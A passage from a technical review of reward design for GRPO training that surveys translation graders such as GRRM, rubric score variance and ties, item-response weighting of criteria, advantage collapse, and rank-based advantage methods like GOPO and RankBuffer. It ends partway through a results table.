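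Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. On the 2023 English–German data, chrF and BERTScore had been among the weakest metrics at ranking translations of the same source, at 0.267 and 0.325. The 2025 task used harder source texts and many new languages. The organisers also had people rate only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most by chrF, which may have helped chrF. The older metrics also need a human reference, which most open-ended training lacks.

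*Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports how accurately evaluators based on language models rank pairs of translations of the same source. Four of them ranked between 59.3% and 63.0% of pairs in the same order as MQM scores, while guessing would get about half right if no pairs tie. The paper also reports how well each evaluator located the errors that annotators had marked. The evaluator with the best F1, 35.5 out of 100, had the lowest ranking accuracy of the four, and the one with the highest ranking accuracy had an F1 of 31.4. Four evaluators with similar results are weak evidence, but the mismatch resembles the one between pooled agreement and order on rubrics.

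### Scoring translations together

One possible remedy is to show the grader the alternatives. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* after finding that their language-model metric was less robust across languages than conventional trained metrics. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such a grader specifically for GRPO.

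Their argument starts with ties between candidate translations. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 score the candidates one at a time, and then score all the candidates for a source together. When scoring separately, Gemini gave the maximum score to 28–64% of candidates, depending on the dataset. When scoring together, it gave the maximum to 22–40%. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

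One of their examples is a Chinese restaurant notice saying that customers pay 75% of the price. One translation says "75% off" and the other "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both a 10 when it scored them separately, because each is fluent and plausible by itself. When it scored them together, the contradiction was obvious, and it gave the wrong translation a 1.

#### Training the grader

Frontier models are too slow and expensive for a training loop, so Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to grade translations instead. The resulting Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) reads the source and up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks the translations (for example, A > B = C) and scores each one.

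The training data came from about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. For each source, the researchers sampled two to four translations from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, added the human translation half of the time, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank and score the group. GRRM first learned to imitate these annotations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ranking accuracy:

$$R_{\mathrm{acc}} = \frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{sgn}(r_i-r_j)=\mathrm{sgn}(q_i-q_j)\right]$$

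Here $r_i$ is GRRM's score for translation $i$, $q_i$ is Gemini's score, and the bracket is 1 when both scores put a pair in the same order or both tie it. If Gemini ranks three translations A > B = C and GRRM ranks them A > B > C, two of the three pairs match and the reward is 0.67.

A second reward compares the gap between GRRM's two scores for each pair with the gap between Gemini's. An exact match earns 1, an error of one point 0.6, an error of two points 0.2, and a larger error nothing. GRRM gets neither reward if its scores contradict its stated ranking. The second reward suits GRPO, which uses the gaps between scores as well as their order.

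#### Ranking results

The researchers tested the graders on five sets of translations that people had rated and on a challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms. The first column of figures below averages the five human-rated sets. Each figure is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, and a tie counts as correct only if the reference also has a tie.

| Grader | Scores translations | Human-rated sets | Challenge set |
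|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | separately | 57.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | together | 66.4 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | separately | 52.6 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | together | 64.9 | 81.8 |
| 7B model trained to analyse one translation | separately | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| 7B reward model trained on preference pairs | separately | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | separately | 62.8 | 46.7 |
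| GRRM | together | 62.5 | 73.9 |

Scoring translations together helped both large models, by 9 and 12 percentage points on the human-rated sets. The benefit is less clear among the trained graders. GRRM did no better on the human-rated sets than CometKiwi-XXL or the reward model trained on preferences, which both score each translation separately and write no analysis. GRRM's higher average in the paper comes entirely from the challenge set.

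That set is the weaker test. Each item pairs an expert's translation with the best of four machine translations, and the researchers assume that the expert's is better. Ties therefore count as errors, just as reversals do, so a grader that often gives both translations the maximum score will do badly even if it seldom prefers the wrong one. In GRPO, a tie does less harm than a reversal.

The human-rated sets are easier to rank than a real group of rollouts. Yang and colleagues noticed that randomly chosen candidates often had nearly the same human score, close to the maximum, so they required each test group to include the best- and worst-rated candidates for its source. This makes the ranking test less ambiguous, but a good policy would produce the close groups they avoided. The candidates also came from different translation systems. GRRM would therefore probably be less accurate on rollouts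 from one policy than the table suggests.

#### GRRM as the reward in GRPO

Yang and colleagues then used GRRM to train a translation policy, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, on about 150,000 examples in ten languages with four rollouts per prompt. They trained other copies with different rewards. GPT-OSS-120B scored the translations against a human reference, on a scale that appears to run to 100.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
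|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT, a metric that uses a human reference | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi, a smaller version | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Reward model trained on preference pairs | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Model trained to analyse one translation | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

GRRM produced the best policy in every column. The choice of reward hardly mattered for translation into English, but two of the rewards failed for other target languages, and the policies trained on them tended to answer in English regardless. Those graders had been trained only on Chinese–English data and evidently didn't penalise a fluent answer in the wrong language. GRRM did, despite being trained on the same language pair, probably because it compares four rollouts and an English answer stands out beside three Chinese ones. Comparison wouldn't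 help if all four were in English.

The ranking tests didn't predict this failure. On the human-rated English–Chinese set, the preference-trained reward model ordered 66.5% of pairs correctly and GRRM 62.1%. Yet the policy trained with GRRM scored 11 points higher in that direction. The test contained translations from established systems, which rarely answer in the wrong language, so it couldn't show how a grader would treat a policy that did.

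Whether the preference-trained model failed also depended on the policy. When the researchers trained a policy that translates without first writing out its reasoning, that reward model did about as well as GRRM from English into Chinese (85.4 against 85.2) and into the seven other languages (78.2 against 78.9). The grader trained to analyse one translation failed again, scoring 7.1 in the seven languages.

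That grader and GRRM differ in more than whether they score translations together. Gemini labeled that grader's training data by scoring translations separately and GRRM's by scoring them in groups, and its separate scores are less accurate. That grader was also rewarded for matching Gemini's absolute scores, and GRRM for matching its ranking of the translations. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between the policies.

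The paper's theoretical argument uses standardised advantages, but the translation runs appear to have left out the division by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues say the settings largely follow those they used to train GRRM, which omitted it. They also scaled rewards down to between 0 and 0.1 to stabilise training, which would have almost no effect if they had divided by the standard deviation. If they did leave out the division, the size of GRRM's score gaps affected the size of the updates, which makes the spacing reward more important.

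#### Who judged the trained policies

No people rated the translations from the trained policies. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had a translation model write 20 candidates for each source and used a metric to choose one. Choosing with COMET raised the average English–Chinese COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. On translations that people had rated, the selection metric's scores also rose relative to the human scores. Choosing with BLEURT, which correlates with COMET, inflated COMET scores too, so evaluating with a different but related metric is only a partial safeguard.

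GRRM learned from Gemini's judgments, and other language models may share some of Gemini's preferences. The improvement over the starting policy is still fairly well supported, because it appeared with several kinds of evaluator. In translation from English to seven other languages, BLEURT rose from 57.1 to 64.7, and the error score from MetricX-24, another trained metric, fell from 6.0 to 3.4. Two newer language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged a variant of the trained policy better than the starting one on the challenge set. GRRM's lead of about two points over the BLEURT reward in the seven languages is less certain.

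Yang and colleagues also used GRRM to pick the best of four translations after training. This raised the judge's average score from 77.4 to 82.5 for the starting policy, but only from 87.6 to 88.3 for the policy trained with GRRM. The smaller gain fits the possibility, raised in the theory section, that rollouts become more alike as a policy improves. It could also mean that the trained policy had already learned most of what GRRM can recognise, or that the judge's scale leaves little room above 88.

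### What carries over to other tasks

The weak ranking of good answers to one prompt should carry over, and so should the improvement when a language model sees them together.

The size of the benefit may not carry over to longer responses. A translation segment is a sentence or a short paragraph, so a grader can compare four versions phrase by phrase. Four long medical answers would give it far more to compare, and GRPO often uses groups of eight or sixteen. Yang and colleagues warn that GRRM may rank less accurately on groups much larger than those it trained on, and that it can give a high score to the best of four bad translations because it judges only within the group.

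The source text also gives translators a shared standard that other tasks lack. It determines what a translation has to convey, so many differences between two versions are errors an annotator can point to. When two good medical answers include different advice, listing errors doesn't show which is better.

Even in translation, expert rankings can depend on the annotation scheme. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that rankings of whole systems are inconsistent across several schemes, in part because MQM and ESA emphasise accuracy, where machine systems now outscore human references. Its own scheme includes a severity level for negligible or arguable errors. MQM has no equivalent level, so *Beyond Prompts* drops those errors when it converts the annotations to MQM. Two good translations that differ only in such details therefore tie under MQM, although a careful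 reader might prefer one of them.

Freitag and colleagues used professional translators to evaluate English–German and Chinese–English output because earlier research had found crowdsourced ratings unreliable for high-quality translations. A developer who wants comparable data on legal or medical answers would need lawyers or doctors to read several good answers to each prompt closely enough to notice small differences.

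In most of the translation data, annotators scored each version by itself, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that their ratings might change if they compared several at once. The task at WMT 2026 (28 and 29 October) will use human ratings from a method described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which people evaluate multiple translations of a source together. It also has a separate test for detecting error-free segments.

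## Measurements of score spread and ties in rollout groups

Several papers from 2026 measured how graders score groups of rollouts from the policy in training, rather than translations from different systems. They counted how often two rollouts tie, how often every rollout in a group gets the same score, and how often grading a group a second time gives the same order. The counts don't require an expert, so a developer can repeat them throughout training.

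### Variation within a prompt

The most detailed figures come from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three small policies with eight rollouts in each group, and had GPT-5.5 judge every rollout on every criterion. They used four sets of prompts: Medical and Science, which have automatically generated rubrics; RaR Science, from Gunjal and colleagues; and RubricBench, which has human-annotated rubrics.

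Most criteria didn't separate the rollouts in a group. The share with the same verdict for every rollout ranged from 52% to 81% across the twelve combinations of dataset and policy. For the main policy, Qwen3.5-4B, it was 61% on Medical and 81% on RaR Science. If GPT-5.5's count is about right, the formula for minimum agreement on separating criteria implies that a grader with 90% pooled agreement is correct on at least 75% of those criteria in the Medical groups, but could be correct on as few as 49% in the RaR Science groups.

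The scores also vary much more between prompts than within them. Yazdani and colleagues report the share of the total score variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. For weighted rubric scores in groups of eight, this within-prompt share was 15.7% on Medical and 17.6% on Science. The reported share grows with group size, from 9.2% and 10.1% for groups of two to 17.3% and 19.8% for groups of 32, but this growth looks like an artefact. Dividing by $n$ when computing a variance from $n$ values gives, on average, only $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance. Correcting for that gives about 18% on Medical and 20% on Science at every group size.

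So about four-fifths of the variance disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The version of Grader A that gives every response its prompt's average score would have a pooled correlation of about 0.9 with these scores. The standard deviation within a prompt is still about half of that between prompts, whereas the example of four similar responses in the theory section assumed about a tenth. Some of the measured variation comes from the grader's errors, so true quality probably varies less.

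In groups of eight, 5.8% of rollout pairs on Medical and 20.6% on Science had exactly the same score. These shares hardly changed with group size.

### A second reading of the same rollouts

Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same responses three times to see how much of the spread is noise. They call a criterion uncertain if between 10% and 90% of 48 rollouts meet it. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns use weighted rubric scores.

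| Dataset | Verdicts that match, all criteria | Verdicts that match, uncertain criteria | Tied pairs | Untied pairs that keep their order | All pairs with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 94.6 | 90.5 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Science | 95.0 | 90.3 | 13.3 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| RaR Science | 95.2 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 25.4 |
| Average | 94.9 | 88.9 | 25.3 | 70.6 | 54.1 |

Verdict agreement is nearly the same on all three datasets and slightly higher on RaR Science than on the other two. But the share of pairs with a stable order falls from about three in four on Medical to one in four on RaR Science, so a developer who looked only at verdict agreement would think the grader equally dependable on all three.

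A small change in the verdicts can change the order of the responses. Judging by the number of grader calls, each Medical response is graded on about 30 criteria. Since 5.4% of verdicts differ between readings, two readings of the same response disagree on one or two criteria. Two rollouts from the same policy may not differ on many more criteria than that.

Xie and colleagues reported only an average over all items, which left open whether a grader's consistency varies between criteria. The drop on uncertain criteria shows that GPT-5.5 repeats its verdicts less often on the criteria that separate the rollouts.

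These figures compare the grader only with itself, so they reflect its noise but not its bias. Ties aside, if two independent readings agree on the order of 70.6% of pairs, noise alone prevents a single reading from ordering more than 82% of pairs correctly.

Yazdani and colleagues also tested how much the order depends on which criteria the rubric includes. They split each rubric at random into two halves, scored every rollout in a training group with each half, and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau. The average tau was 0.27 on Medical, 0.25 on RubricBench, 0.22 on Science and 0.12 on RaR Science. Without ties, a tau of 0.27 would mean that the two halves order only about 63% of pairs the same way. A group counts as zero if either half gives every rollout the same score, which lowers the averages.

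Across 48 rollouts for a prompt, the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria was between 0.04 and 0.12. A response that meets one criterion is therefore only slightly more likely than others to meet another, so a ranking by total score depends heavily on which criteria are chosen. The low correlations could come from noisy verdicts, but the criteria may also measure different things.

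### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

Yazdani and colleagues propose replacing the weighted sum with a method from exam scoring. In item response theory, each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Here the criteria take the place of questions, and the rollouts take the place of students. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

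$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how quickly that chance rises with quality. The method finds the quality $z$ that best fits all the verdicts on a response, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. GRPO uses that value as the score. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the researchers update it with the verdicts from every training step.

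Suppose a rubric has two criteria with equal weights and a discrimination of 1. The first has a difficulty of 0, so an average response has a 50% chance of meeting it. The second has a difficulty of 2, which lowers that chance to about 2%. If one rollout meets only the first criterion and another meets only the second, a weighted sum gives them the same score. The item response model scores the first rollout 0.43 and the second 0.62, because meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality. Likewise, missing a criterion that nearly every response meets lowers the score more than missing one that half of them meet.

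The method therefore gives the most weight to surprising verdicts. This is sensible if the verdicts are correct, but a grader's mistake on a criterion that almost every response meets is also surprising. The researchers tried allowing for such mistakes by putting a floor and a ceiling on the probability, but these versions of the model did not predict the verdicts any better.

The item response model also does not use the rubric's weights. In the fever example, the rubric's author gave the warning signs four times the weight of the advice on fluids, but the model would count the two equally if they had the same difficulty and discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues chose this deliberately, since weights describe how much a criterion should count and their model measures how informative a verdict is. For medical advice, however, an author may have given a criterion a high weight because failing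 it is dangerous.

#### Did the new scores order rollouts better?

The new scores varied more within a prompt. In groups of eight, the share of variance within prompts rose from 15.7% to 17.5% on Medical and from 17.6% to 24.1% on Science. The share of tied pairs fell to 3.6% on Medical and 19.1% on Science.

The extra variation could just be noise. Adding an independent random number to every Medical score, with the same variance as the existing differences within a prompt, would raise the within-prompt share of variance from about 18% to 31% and remove every tie, but make the order worse. The repeated readings make this explanation less likely, because the share of pairs with a stable order across readings rose from 54.1% to 59.5% with item response scores. But that result comes from a version that fitted the model separately to 48 rollouts for each rubric, six times the size of a training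 group.

The researchers also predicted whether each rollout met a held-out criterion from its verdicts on the others. The item response model and a simple average of the other verdicts both scored 0.658 at separating rollouts that met the criterion from those that didn't, on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guesswork. So the model broke ties and gave more repeatable scores, but it was no better than an unweighted average at identifying which rollouts would meet a held-out criterion.

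Whether the model handled noise better than a plain count of satisfied criteria also depended on the kind of noise. When the researchers corrupted the verdicts on 30% of the criteria, the model's advantages stayed closer to their uncorrupted values than the plain count's did. But the plain count did better when the grader was too lenient towards longer responses, a common kind of bias.

#### Training results

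The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with each kind of score. Averaged over the four datasets, it met about 71% of criteria before training, 73.4% after training with weighted sums, and 75.1% after training with item response scores. Item response scores did 0.1 points better than weighted sums with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.2 points worse with Qwen3.5-2B. Each condition had one training run, and the reported intervals cover only variation between prompts, so the result for Qwen3.5-4B could partly be luck.

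A clearer benefit was shorter answers. The policies trained on item response scores had a lower median response length in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen3.5-2B, training with weighted sums more than doubled the average length, while training with item response scores raised it by 22%.

Knowing which criteria separate the rollouts also reduces the grading required. The researchers halved the number of verdicts by choosing the most informative criteria for each group, and the resulting policy still scored within 0.1 points of one trained on weighted sums of the whole rubric. Choosing half the criteria at random lowered the score of the policy trained on weighted sums by 2.3 points.

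### Groups in which every rollout gets one score

Some papers call it advantage collapse when every rollout in a group gets the same score. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the rubrics change during training. They started with EvoLM, an existing method in which one model writes both the responses and the rubrics, training on each task in turn for a fixed number of steps. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, graded each response against the whole rubric and returned a single score.

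On 100 fixed prompts, the share of collapsed groups was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from steps 400 to 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The share of rubrics in a readable format rose from 70% at step 200 to 99% at step 600, but 27% of groups still collapsed at step 600. With only 100 prompts, the increase at step 1,000 is uncertain, but a large share of groups was uninformative at every checkpoint.

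Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to a rubric that stays the same while the policy learns to meet it. Their data clearly show the policy learning to meet the rubric. Of the 32,653 groups from their own training runs, 24.5% collapsed, and in 95.5% of the collapsed groups every response had scored at least 0.8. These figures imply that collapse occurred in about 31% of the groups whose scores were all that high, compared with under 5% of the rest. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure collapse with a rubric that stayed fixed throughout. A small grader that scores too leniently would also produce this pattern.

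#### Changing the rubric when scores stop varying

Rollouts in a group may tie because they are almost identical, in which case no change to the rubric will help, or because they differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues separate these cases by measuring how many word sequences the rollouts share and how close their meanings are according to a text-embedding model. Their method leaves both kinds of group out of the policy update, but saves the groups with varied responses to train the rubric writer. It switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups have high, nearly equal scores, and switches back to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

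To train the rubric writer, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a saved group, and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between them. The reward is

$$\mathrm{clip}_{[-1,1]}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the gaps between the two responses' scores under the old and new rubrics. A rubric that reverses the order gets a negative reward. This is a weakness, because the order comes from a rubric that the method has just classified as unable to separate the responses. If that order was wrong, the new rubric earns its reward by making the same mistake more strongly. When the old scores are tied, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. In the researchers' diagnostics, about 5% of cases had an old gap below 0.025.

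With this method, the share of collapsed groups stayed between 22% and 29% over 700 steps, including 500 policy updates, and showed no upward trend, but the average standard deviation within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. EvoLM's 44% collapse rate was also measured after 500 policy updates, but on a different and much smaller set of groups, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

The trained policy averaged 73.0 on eight public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, while EvoLM averaged 71.3. When the researchers included groups whose scores varied little, the policy's average fell to 70.8. Groups with exactly equal scores don't affect the update, so the drop probably came from groups with very small score differences, which standardisation amplifies. The researchers didn't report how much the averages varied between runs.

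### Adding a rubric to right-or-wrong rewards

Uniform groups are also common without rubrics. In *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a search agent, which looks up information in several steps before answering a question. Its basic reward is the overlap between its answer and the known answer. With eight attempts per question, all attempts got the same reward in 41% to 48% of groups, depending on the size of the policy. In most of these groups, the attempts were all right or all wrong.

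The researchers added scores for how well the agent searched. A language model compares successful and unsuccessful attempts at a question and writes criteria that describe the difference, such as naming the person or place precisely in the first query. The method merges similar criteria from different questions into a shared pool and removes those that no longer distinguish between attempts. It applies two criteria from the pool to each group. Qwen3-Plus, the grader, compares selected pairs of attempts on each criterion, and the share of comparisons an attempt wins is added to its reward.

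| Policy | Uniform groups, basic reward | Uniform groups, with added scores | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 32% |

The reduction was largest (54% to 61%) in groups where every attempt was wrong and smaller (18% to 31%) in groups where every attempt was right. Liu and colleagues suggest it was smaller when every attempt was right because the criteria come from contrasts between success and failure and miss the subtler differences between successful searches.

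The reduction shows that the grader gave unequal scores, but a grader that picked winners at random would also do that in most groups. As a safeguard, the method adds a new criterion to the pool only if its scores vary enough and don't correlate negatively with the correctness of the answers. The minimum correlation is zero, though, so a criterion with almost no relation to correctness can pass. The test also can't be run in uniform groups, where correctness doesn't vary. Using the criteria there assumes that whatever distinguishes a successful search from a failed one also distinguishes between two failed ones.

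The researchers multiply the added scores by 0.1 so they don't overwhelm the basic reward. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, this factor has no effect in groups where every response had the same basic reward, as with the small intermediate rewards in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Ranking the responses in such a group wrongly would then influence the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does in other groups.

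### Checks against an outside standard

These experiments mainly compare the grader's scores with its own repeated verdicts, altered versions of those verdicts, or its scores before the change. The papers offer less evidence that the added variation gives better responses higher scores, and in none of the checks did experts rank the rollouts in a training group.

Yazdani and colleagues evaluated their policies by the share of rubric criteria they met, which favours a method that trains on verdicts about the same kind of criteria. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on ResearchQA, another benchmark with rubrics. The policies trained on item response scores did 0.1 to 0.7 points better than those trained on weighted sums. These very small differences suggest that training on item response scores doesn't harm quality on other rubrics.

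Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics more directly, on two public benchmarks that label which response to a prompt is better. With the small grader used in training, their rubrics scored 49.2% on RewardBench2 and 35.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 46.0% and 32.2% for EvoLM's. The JudgeBench scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, which suggests that ties count as misses there and that part of the gain may come from breaking ties. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the new rubrics still scored higher, with 65.7% against 63.4% on RewardBench2 and 62.2% against 57.9% on JudgeBench. Because the labels don't depend on the rubrics, this is the best evidence in the four papers that a change that kept scores from collapsing also made them rank responses more accurately. However, the benchmark responses aren't rollouts from the policy being trained.

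The same paper also gives a reason for caution about such tests. A conventional reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, scored 86.4% on RewardBench2, much higher than any of the rubric methods, but the policy trained on it had the lowest benchmark average, at 63.5.

Liu and colleagues use the known answer to each question as their outside standard. Measured by exact matches, the added scores improved the three policies by 1.5 to 2.0 points over ordinary GRPO. When Qwen3-Plus judged whether the answers were correct in meaning, the gains were 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points from the smallest policy to the largest. Qwen3-Plus had also supplied the training scores, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found almost the same gains. The added variation was therefore probably useful on average, but these results don't show that the order was right in the formerly uniform groups, because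 the method added scores to the other groups too.

One of their comparisons shows that extra variation can lower accuracy. They replaced the shared criteria about the search with a separate rubric for each question, written from the question and its answer, and added the grader's rating to the reward with the same factor of 0.1. The 14-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell to 56.7%, compared with 60.8% for GRPO without a rubric and 62.8% with the shared criteria.

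Ahmadi and colleagues designed their rewards for heart-related questions to vary more within a group of rollouts. Their 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502, close to the 0.508 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A clinician judged 61% of responses clinically acceptable, 63% ready to give to a patient and fewer than 2% unsafe. The clinician rated finished answers, so these ratings don't test how the grader ordered the rollouts. The accuracy comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's variance, because the model went through supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The two best reward formulas, one of which took account of the number of criteria in a rubric, gave almost the same accuracy, 0.502 and 0.498.

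## Training experiments that change how responses are compared

Varied scores are useful only if they lead to a better policy. Several experiments test this by keeping the prompts and starting policy fixed and changing how they convert a group's scores into advantages. Some change only this conversion, whereas the reweighted rubrics in the previous section changed the scores themselves. Others also have the grader read two or more responses at once instead of one, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered.

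### Keeping only the order

A reward model learns from choices between pairs of responses, so it may order two responses more reliably than it measures the distance between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, therefore discard the distances. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, ranks the rollouts in a group from 1 (best) to $G$ (worst) and sets each advantage from the rank $\rho_i$:

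$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, GOPO always assigns advantages of +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29 and their negatives. In a group of three, scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 give advantages of +0.83, +0.58 and −1.41 in standard GRPO, and +2, 0 and −2 in GOPO. The middle response is nearly as good as the best one, but GOPO does not reinforce it.

Suppose a group has seven good answers with nearly equal scores and one bad answer far below them. Standard GRPO gives the bad answer about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38, so most of the update discourages the bad answer. GOPO spreads the seven good answers evenly from +2 down to −1.43. If noise decides their order, it affects the update much more in GOPO than in GRPO. However, a single wrong score far from the rest can't dominate the update in GOPO as it can in GRPO.

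Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on summarisation and chat with both GOPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and the answer that won on most criteria won the comparison. The table gives the share of comparisons that GOPO won, averaged over three sampling temperatures. The columns for all checkpoints also average over eight or ten points in training.

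| Policy | Summarisation, all checkpoints | Summarisation, last | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GOPO's advantage is consistent but small. Choi and colleagues overstate it when they claim that the GOPO policy will tie or win wherever training stops. For example, near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter GOPO policy won only 46% of summarisation comparisons at a temperature of 0.5.

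GOPO also learned faster than GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy took 100 of 200 steps to match GRPO's best validation reward on summarisation, and 125 on chat. At those points, GPT-5 preferred it to the final GRPO policy 52% of the time on summarisation and 53% on chat.

Part of this speed may come from larger advantages. The average squared advantage in standard GRPO is 1 for every group. In GOPO it is

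$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues derive this themselves and connect it with their observation that GOPO policies move away from the starting model faster. Larger advantages also weaken the penalty that holds the policy near the reference model, because the penalty stays the same size. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would give them the same average size as GOPO's, and a run with that change would show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

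### Win rates and pairwise comparisons

The image-generation study by Wang and colleagues, which proposed replacing scores with win rates, includes a cleaner test of ranks. If a group has no ties and one set of scores decides every comparison, a response's win rate is

$$w_i = \frac{G-\rho_i}{G-1}$$

GOPO's advantage equals $4w_i - 2$. Wang and colleagues standardise the win rates, so their advantages keep the same average size as in GRPO.

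The Pref-GRPO researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an image-generation model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per group. In one run, the reward was the score from UnifiedReward, a model that rates each image separately. In another, they converted the same scores into win rates. The full Pref-GRPO method uses a different reward model, which picks the better of two images.

They evaluated the policies on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image matched its prompt. The table also gives results on GenEval, an older benchmark that uses conventional image-recognition tools.

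| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Discarding the distances between scores added 0.7 points on UniGenBench and 0.9 on GenEval. Replacing the reward model with a pairwise one added another 5.1 and 2.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the switch to relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. Their sample images partly support this, because converting the scores to win rates was enough to reduce the drift towards dark images. But most of the benchmark gain came from the pairwise model, which was trained separately and may judge images better for reasons unrelated to seeing two at once.

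They also tested how much random errors matter by reversing 10% of the pairwise outcomes during training. The policy's score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 on UniGenBench and from 70.53 to 70.12 on GenEval. A small loss is expected in theory, because random reversals turn an expected win rate of $w$ into $0.1 + 0.8w$, and standardisation removes both the offset and the scale, leaving only the added noise. A pairwise model that always prefers a certain style would make errors that standardisation doesn't remove, and this test doesn't measure how much damage those would do.

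### Placing rollouts among anchors

Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of computation when groups are large. *RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the work by keeping a list of earlier responses to each prompt, called anchors, ordered from worst to best. It ranks a new group in two stages.

1. The grader reads the anchors and one rollout, and decides where in the list the rollout belongs. Four anchors create five possible intervals, including one below the worst anchor and one above the best.
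2. When two or more rollouts land in the same interval, the grader reads those rollouts together and ranks them.

For example, if three answers to the fever question all land between the third and fourth anchors, the grader makes one extra call to order those three. Joining the intervals gives a complete ranking of the group. A rollout in position $q_i$, counted from 0 for the worst, gets the reward

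$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2q_i}{G-1}$$

The researchers add a reward for following the required format and standardise the total as in GRPO. Without the format reward, the advantages in a group of eight are ±1.43, ±1.02, ±0.61 and ±0.20, which are smaller than GOPO's.

The anchors change during training. A rollout that the grader places above the best anchor can become the new top anchor, and when three or more rollouts fall between the same two neighboring anchors, the middle one becomes an anchor. The method drops inner anchors that attract no rollouts for several epochs. The average list grew from four anchors to 7.5 over four epochs, mostly through additions at the top and in the middle. The grader therefore increasingly placed the policy's answers above the original reference answers, as it would if the policy were improving.

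However, the anchors affect only the order of rollouts within a group, so a group whose rollouts all beat the best anchor gets the same advantages as one whose rollouts all fall below the worst.

#### Results

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per group and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the grader. The other methods in the table below used the same grader to score each rollout separately against a rubric. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and DAPO is another variant of GRPO. The last column is the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and instruction following.

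| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 31.1 | 9.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 | 35.0 |
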